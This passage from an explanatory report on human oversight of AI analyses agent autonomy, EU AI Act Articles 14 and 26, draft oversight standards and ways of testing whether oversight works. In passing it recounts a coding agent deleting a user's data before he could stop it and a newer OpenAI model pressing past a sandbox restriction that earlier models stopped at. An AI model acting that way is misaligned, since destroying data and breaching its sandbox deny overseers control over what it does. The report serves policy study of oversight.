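| Auditability | People can reconstruct what the agent did | Only 20% of the developers in Wu's survey log or audit agents' actions |
| Interruptibility | People can stop the agent | No help to Lemkin, who learned of the deletion too late |
| Runtime assurance | Checks continue while the agent is running | OpenAI's long-running model, before the new monitor |

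The remaining principles are traceable identity, validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability, legibility and human oversight. Human oversight is one of ten principles, and most of the others have to hold before a person can oversee anything. The participants acknowledged that the evidence for the principles varies, and that managing several agents together is still a research problem. They also wanted research on how to verify oversight that companies have handed over to AI systems, which auto mode has already made a practical question.

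Neither text is binding. A company that follows them still has to decide how many prompts a person can handle in a day and what hit rate is good enough.

### Can an agent earn its autonomy?

Many developers treat an agent like a new colleague, checking everything at first and less as good results accumulate. This is sensible where mistakes are frequent. If an agent gets one script in ten wrong, a team will find out within a few weeks, and continuing to check every line from an agent that gets one in 500 wrong would be wasteful.

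But a short clean record can't rule out rare failures, as in Utah's prescription pilot. Suppose a team makes ten production changes a week and wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 destroys data. It would need about 3,000 consecutive changes without data loss, which would take nearly six years. If the vendor replaces the model every four months, the team will make only about 170 changes with each one. A perfect record over those changes is compatible with a true failure rate of 1 in 57.

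The team could combine the records of successive models, but only if the models behave alike, and OpenAI's experience suggests they may not. Its earlier models had a clean record at a sandbox restriction because they gave up when they reached it, and a more capable model did not match that record. The FSB noted that new tools and prompts can also change an agent's behaviour.

An agent's record can also look good because reviewers caught its mistakes, as could have happened in Utah while physicians checked every renewal. If a developer refuses three dangerous commands in a year, the database stays intact and the agent looks safe. The team should count refused and corrected actions as the agent's failures, and plant a few errors to test whether reviewers notice them.

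Vendors are better placed than their customers to gather evidence. A vendor with millions of users can observe 3,000 production changes much faster than one customer can, and it can replay known failures on a new model before release, as OpenAI did. But pooled evidence gives an average, and a customer with an unusual database may be far from it. Replays test only for failures that somebody has already seen.

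Ghanem bases an agent's autonomy on five properties of the action: its consequences, whether people can reverse it, how urgent it is, how easily they can verify it, and whether an attacker might influence it. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey reached a similar view from experience. When asked what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, they named reliability, but more than half of the answers also called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

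A track record is therefore a reasonable basis for giving an agent freedom over actions whose worst result is tolerable, provided that a new model starts again with closer checks. When the worst result is not tolerable, changing the action to limit the harm is quicker than building a track record. If the shop keeps the old address column for 30 days after every migration, a failure rate of 1 in 57 means an occasional morning of repairs, and the shop doesn't have to wait six years to find out whether the agent is reliable enough.

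## EU law and standards on human oversight

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a company that uses AI to sort job applicants in the EU will have less choice about how closely to oversee it than an online shop has with a coding agent. Article 14 requires the provider, which develops the system and places it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the deployer, which uses the system, to appoint those people.

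### Which systems the rules cover, and from when

National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two groups of high-risk systems. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, credit scoring, policing and migration. AI can also be high-risk if it acts as a safety component in a product, such as a medical device, covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

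The Act therefore covers few of the cases described so far. Cars, ships and trains have their own laws, such as the UN vehicle regulations, and Article 14 does not apply to them directly. Trading algorithms and ordinary coding agents are not on the Annex III list. But a company that uses someone else's AI tool to build an agent for screening CVs can itself become a provider, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

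Putting a person in the loop does not exempt a system from high-risk classification under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI*, which went out for consultation in May 2026. Arthur Cox's summary, *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, explains that human involvement can't change what a system is for or the area it is used in, so it can't change the classification. The provider must ensure human oversight because the system is high-risk.

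The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the regulation also clarified a grace period. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, with a separate deadline for public authorities. Some employers could therefore be using systems without Article 14 oversight well into the 2030s.

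### Article 14, clause by clause

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". A provider breaches this design duty by selling a system that nobody could oversee, even if no harm follows.

Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in proper use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. Given the experiments on automation bias, a provider would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a busy recruiter accepting a ranking without reading the CVs. The paragraph gives particular weight to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

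Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider must identify the measures before selling the system, and can build them in where technically feasible, assign them to the deployer, or do both. For example, a provider of CV-sorting software might build in a 24-hour delay before any rejection goes out and specify that a trained recruiter should review rejections during that time.

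Paragraph 4 lists five things that the overseers must be able to do:

| Ability | Example in CV sorting |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Notice that it has stopped recommending anyone over 50 |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that seeing a low score first may affect their own view of an applicant |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 80 is not an 80% chance of doing the job well |
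| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Invite an applicant whom it rejected |
| Intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure | Suspend sorting without losing any applications |

The second ability is the weakest of these because the provider has to make overseers aware of automation bias but need not show that they resist it. Awareness is probably not enough, since in Dratsch's experiment wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

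The stop button must bring the system to a halt in a safe state, so a button that only cuts the power may not comply. A provider whose AI system balances an electricity grid, for example, would need a way to stop the AI while the grid keeps running, such as returning to fixed settings.

All five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 sets no response time, so a provider of high-risk AI has to justify its own figure. By comparison, EU rules for trading algorithms require an alert within five seconds, and British nuclear inspectors use a 30-minute rule.

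### Two people for a face match

Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose a stadium scans 50,000 visitors for people it has banned, and the system produces 20 correct matches and 50 false ones. Each checker wrongly confirms 10% of the false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of the correct ones.

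| Checking | Innocent visitors stopped | Banned visitors stopped, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 5 | 18 |
| Two checkers, independent mistakes | 0.5 | 16.2 |
| Two checkers, the second always agreeing with the first | 5 | 18 |

The word "separately" matters because the second checker protects visitors only by judging independently. A recital to the Act, which helps to interpret it but creates no duties, makes the requirement easier to satisfy. It allows the person operating the system to be one of the two checkers and accepts that an automatic log of both verifications may be sufficient. However, such a log can't show whether the second person looked at the faces before pressing "confirm".

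Paragraph 5 also lets EU or national lawmakers waive the requirement for a second person in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The exception may be defensible when police have only minutes to find a missing child, but it allows lawmakers to remove the safeguard where mistakes do the most harm, because a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refused entry.

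### What the deployer has to do

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, deployers must take technical and organisational measures to make sure that they use a system according to the provider's instructions. The rest of the article includes these duties:

- They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support.
- They must monitor the system and tell the provider about problems. If they have reason to think that it presents a serious risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend it and inform the authorities.
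- They must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.
- Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, as paragraph 7 of *Article 26* specifies.

The requirement that overseers have authority would help in cases like Poland's system for sorting jobseekers, where some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. If such a system counted as high-risk, an inspector could object that the advisers had no real authority to oversee it. The requirement that overseers have support gives a similar, though vaguer, basis for objecting to the advisers' workloads. The two articles cover three of the four conditions that the EDPS lists for effective oversight: the means to intervene, information and the freedom to override. They do little about the fourth, the overseer's intentions, so a competent recruiter could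 still approve everything in order to go home early.

Article 26 lets deployers organise their own staff when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. But Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that EU member states may keep or introduce laws that protect workers more than the Act does when employers use AI, and may encourage collective agreements that do the same. A union could therefore negotiate for a manager to approve every shift that an algorithm assigns, even if Article 14 does not require it.

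### May a high-risk system run unattended?

The Act doesn't specify whether someone must watch the system as it runs. "Effectively overseen" could be read as requiring this, because people must be able to oversee the system while it is in use, and the listed abilities include monitoring, intervening and pressing a stop button. An operator asleep at home can do none of these. Someone who reads the logs the next morning can't prevent harm that occurred overnight, and preventing harm is part of the stated aim.

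The opposing reading relies on proportionality. If measures only have to be commensurate with risk and context, an alert or a later review should be enough for some systems. "In use" can also mean the months or years for which a company uses a system, rather than every minute it runs. The recital on oversight supports this reading because it mentions mechanisms that help people decide "if, when and how to intervene", and a person who must decide when to intervene need not be intervening all the time.

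Paragraph 5 also suggests that Article 14 does not require a person to monitor a system live. In it, legislators explicitly required people to check every output before anyone acts on it, but only for biometric identification. Live monitoring would be useless for systems that act as fast as grid balancing, so requiring it would either prohibit those systems or make companies pay for monitoring that has no effect.

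Oversight measures commensurate with a system's "level of autonomy" should become stronger as autonomy rises, so a company can't argue that its system needs less oversight simply because it works without human help.

On balance, the proportionality reading fits the text better, but the word "effectively" limits it. Alerting an on-call operator to a fault is not effective oversight if the fault does harm before the operator can arrive.

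Later review is easier to defend if the harm is reversible. Suppose CV-sorting software rejects 400 applicants at 2 a.m., 4 of them wrongly. If it e-mails them immediately, a recruiter who arrives at 9 can only apologise and reopen their applications. If it holds the e-mails until noon, the recruiter can still correct mistakes before anyone is affected. But a recruiter who samples 40 of the 400 rejections will come across only 0.4 of the 4 mistakes on average. Sampling might reveal a pattern over several weeks, but it would not protect most of the wrongly rejected applicants, each of whom has a right to fair treatment.

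A high-risk system can therefore probably run lawfully with nobody watching, but only if the company has made competent people responsible for overseeing it and can show that they would act in time or that automatic limits cover the cases where they couldn't. This is an interpretation, and no court can test it against a real high-risk system until the rules apply. The Commission could clarify the point sooner, since *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidance on the high-risk requirements among its plans for 2026.

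Other laws may still require human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. If an exception allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention. Unlike constant monitoring, this intervention happens after the decision and on request.

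### The draft European standard

Companies will look to a technical standard for more precise answers. According to the European Commission, a system that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. An authority that disagrees must then prove that the system does not comply. Human oversight is one of ten subjects on which the Commission requested standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations.

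Human oversight now has its own draft European standard, prEN 18229-3 ("prEN" marks a draft). According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and it is not specific to any sector. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, used an early draft that also covered logging and transparency as a technical reference in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025).

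*AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, gives the draft's table of contents, but the text of the clauses is not freely available. DIN sells the draft from €105.20, and the British standards body, BSI, offered it for reading and comment. The clause titles show which subjects the draft covers, but not how demanding its requirements are.

The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories:

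- **Retrospective review**, in which people examine what the system has done.
- **Alert-triggered intervention**, in which people act when the system or a monitor calls them.
- **Continuous monitoring**, in which people watch while it runs.

If the final standard keeps all three, it will support the view that a live watcher is only one way to comply. But a standard cannot change the law, and a court could still decide that retrospective review is not effective for a particular use.

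Several other titles correspond to problems in earlier cases:

| Title in the draft | Problem a provider would have to solve |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | How long people have before a fault does harm |
| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | What protects people when nobody can act in time, as in grid balancing |
| Overload and conflict | How many alerts one person can handle, and presumably what happens when duties or instructions clash |
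| Limitations on residual risk | How much danger the provider may leave to the deployer's staff |
| Testing for automation bias | Whether overseers reject wrong outputs in practice |
| Disregard, override and reverse | Three separate functions, since ignoring a result is different from undoing it |
| Safe state transition | How to stop without causing harm |

Overload can prevent an operator from responding within the reaction timeframe. Suppose each alert must be resolved within 15 minutes, and one operator needs 6 minutes per alert. The operator can handle 10 an hour. If 12 an hour arrive, the wait grows by 12 minutes every hour, and after 45 minutes a new alert will take longer than 15 minutes to resolve. Oversight is then no longer effective, even though the operator and the fault are unchanged. A provider that tests response times with one alert at a time would not discover this problem.

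The draft probably gives no numbers for such cases. Its clauses on reaction timeframe, the choice of measures, infeasible intervention, overload and the review of assignments all begin on the same two pages. A document for every sector could also hardly set one response time for both job applications and gas supplies. The draft more likely requires providers to set and justify their own.

The separate title on testing for automation bias may be the most useful, because Article 14 mentions only awareness of the bias. For biometric identification, the draft has clauses on preventing the use of unreviewed matches and on keeping reviewers independent of each other. The recital accepts a log of two confirmations, which leaves a gap that a strict independence clause could close.

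### An enquiry without a published result

The public enquiry on prEN 18229-3 ran until 7 October 2026. BSI's page on the draft lists four comments, but neither it nor DIN's page gives the outcome. WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that takes part in the drafting, expected the remaining AI Act standards by early 2027 (*The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written*, 2026).

According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the Official Journal had published the reference of the first AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, by December 2026. A provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity with Article 17, but not with Article 14. After CEN and CENELEC finish the oversight standard, the Commission will have to review it before it can provide that presumption for Article 14.

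Comments from the enquiry may come too late for the first edition. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the AI Act standards. If an enquiry has a positive outcome and they skip the formal vote, they will deal with the comments in the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). If this happens to prEN 18229-3, a serious weakness reported in October 2026 could remain in the standard that providers rely on in December 2027. The alternative may be to have no standard when the law starts to apply, and every provider would then have to guess what "effectively" means.

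WITNESS reports that company representatives make up the overwhelming majority of the standards committees, because few public-interest organisations can spare the time and expertise. Companies know their systems best, but they also have an interest in a standard that accepts cheap forms of oversight as sufficient. Job applicants or welfare claimants would struggle to object to such a standard, since they have to buy the text to read it.

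In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*). The Commission has separately proposed free access to standards developed under EU law (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*), but the Parliament and Council still have to examine the proposal.

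### International standards

ISO/IEC 42105, one of two related documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives guidance on human oversight of AI systems. Work on it began in August 2023, and it had reached a draft by November 2025, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). It recommends practices and sets no requirements that a company could fail to meet.

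ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification from 2024, deals with controllability, meaning whether a person or another external system can intervene in what an AI system does. It covers how to observe the system's state, how to move it to another state, and how to verify that control works. It also treats the transfer of control as a process that takes time and resources. When a car issues a takeover request, for example, the designer has to know who is in control during the ten seconds before the driver responds, and what happens if the driver grabs the wheel and then lets go.

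TS 8200 would therefore help an engineer build a working stop function, while 42105 is more relevant to a manager choosing and supporting the people who use it. Neither gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission prefers to use international standards where it can, but it asked for a new European standard on quality management because the goals and definitions in the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, did not match the Act. Companies that adopt 42105 will probably also need to check whether it matches Article 14.

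### Machines that must not run without a supervisory function

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation is much more specific about autonomous mobile machinery, such as a robot that weeds a field or moves pallets around a warehouse. The safety functions of these machines work without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, the machine must have a supervisory function that lets a supervisor receive information and alerts remotely and give a few commands.

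The regulation limits those orders to stopping the machine, starting it, and moving it to a safe position and state. The supervisor may give them only while the machine's protective devices are working and the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or through cameras. The information the supervisor receives must give a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and warn of dangerous situations that need intervention. If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

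The machine may work without a live watcher, because the regulation defines this supervision as non-permanent, but it must stop when supervision is no longer possible. Article 14 of the AI Act has no equivalent rule. A CV-sorting system could keep rejecting people after the only trained recruiter has left the company, until somebody noticed that the deployer was in breach of Article 26.

The stricter rule works because a weeding robot can usually stop where it is. If the connection drops for ten minutes twice during a ten-hour night, the robot is still available for 96.7% of the shift. A farmer can accept that, but a hospital's patient monitor could not stop every time it lost its connection to the nurses' station.

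The supervisor could also be asleep while the connection is active, so the company would still need a vigilance device or an escalating alarm.

The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation overlap. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explained in May 2026 that the Machinery Regulation was among the laws through which a safety component could become high-risk. The Omnibus amended both laws, as the title in the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) shows, so manufacturers need to read the amended versions together.

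### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green argues that human oversight, which all these rules assume is worth requiring, can make things worse. He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and compared the policies with research on what people can do.

He argues that people mostly cannot perform the oversight that the policies prescribe, because they defer to algorithms, override them at the wrong times and struggle to judge their quality. So the policies, in his view, legitimise flawed systems. An agency that would not dare to let an unreliable algorithm decide on benefits alone can adopt it by promising that a caseworker will make the final decision. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker.

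The vigilance and automation-bias experiments support much of the first step, and Poland's jobseeker system shows how the second can happen. The crash of Uber's test car is a partial parallel from industry. Uber had switched off the Volvo's automatic braking while its own system drove, and the investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that Article 14 does not let providers use oversight to make up for a poor system. A provider must also manage risks, control data quality and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and paragraph 2 treats oversight mainly as protection against the risks that remain. The draft standard's clause on limiting residual risk supports this reading. If the clause sets a real limit, a provider could not sell a hiring system with a 20% error rate by promising that recruiters will catch the mistakes.

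This answers part of the objection. But the provider decides what level of accuracy is appropriate for its product, and may well settle for a lower one if it can point to human review. Green is concerned with that temptation, which the other requirements do not remove.

Another reply is that abolishing the human oversight requirement would leave people less protected, because some wrong decisions would no longer be reviewed by a person. This is true of systems that governments would adopt anyway. But governments may adopt some systems only because the requirement exists, and those systems should be compared with using no algorithm at all.

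Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to present evidence that the planned human oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it. The AI Act requires some of this. Public bodies and certain other deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, describe how they will carry out oversight, and notify the authority of the results. They do not need approval, though, and they can describe an oversight plan without testing it first.

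### Checking compliance by checklist or experiment

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between two ways an inspector could test whether oversight is effective. Checklists are simple but may miss ineffective oversight, while experiments are informative but expensive and specific to one setting.

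Suppose two offices use the same benefits software, training course and override button, but each caseworker reviews 30 decisions a day in office A and 600 in office B. Both offices would pass a checklist that covers training, instructions and buttons. If an experimenter planted 50 wrong decisions in each office, A's caseworkers might catch 30 and B's might catch 10. Allowing for chance, the true share of errors caught would be roughly 46% to 72% in A and 11% to 33% in B, so 50 planted errors are enough to tell the offices apart.

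Waiting for natural errors would take far longer. If 5 decisions in 1,000 are wrong, each office would have to process about 10,000 decisions to produce 50 errors, and somebody would have to re-examine every decision to find them.

Testing for automation bias needs another comparison, in which one group of caseworkers sees the software's wrong suggestions and a similar group judges the same cases without them. If 80% of the unaided group decide correctly but only 55% of the aided group do, the suggestions have lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points on those cases. The experiment should also include many cases where the software is right, because otherwise the aided group will soon learn to distrust it.

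The results apply only to the place and time of the experiment. Office A's hit rate is weak evidence of office B's, although both use the same software, and a provider with 300 customers cannot run a full experiment for each of them. A new version of the software, a change of staff or a doubled workload can also make last year's result obsolete. Caseworkers who know they are being tested may pay more attention than usual, so the planted errors should be unannounced. The errors must also be harmless, so that no real claimant loses a payment because a caseworker missed one.

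Langer and colleagues also point out that compliance with the legal standard is hard to measure. Article 14 does not specify a hit rate, and 60% could be excellent in one job and unacceptable in another. A workable solution is for the deployer to show that the software with its overseers makes fewer harmful errors than the software alone, and no more than the caseworkers made before they had it. These comparisons don't need a universal threshold, but someone still has to decide how many needless overrides to accept for each mistake prevented.

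Checklists are still useful because they take little enough effort to apply to every system, and they would catch a missing stop function or an overseer without permission to override. An authority could require experiments only where a missed error would cause serious and irreversible harm, and accept routine records elsewhere. Deployers must keep logs in any case, but an override rate alone, like the approval rates for coding agents, can't show whether anyone is reading the output.

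Most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own compliance, so no outside body will normally run an experiment before a system goes on sale. If the provider has followed a harmonised standard, an authority that doubts the oversight will have to rebut the presumption of conformity. The authority would have to run the experiment in office B itself if a training slide could satisfy the standard's bias test, whereas a strict test would already have made the provider produce the relevant evidence.
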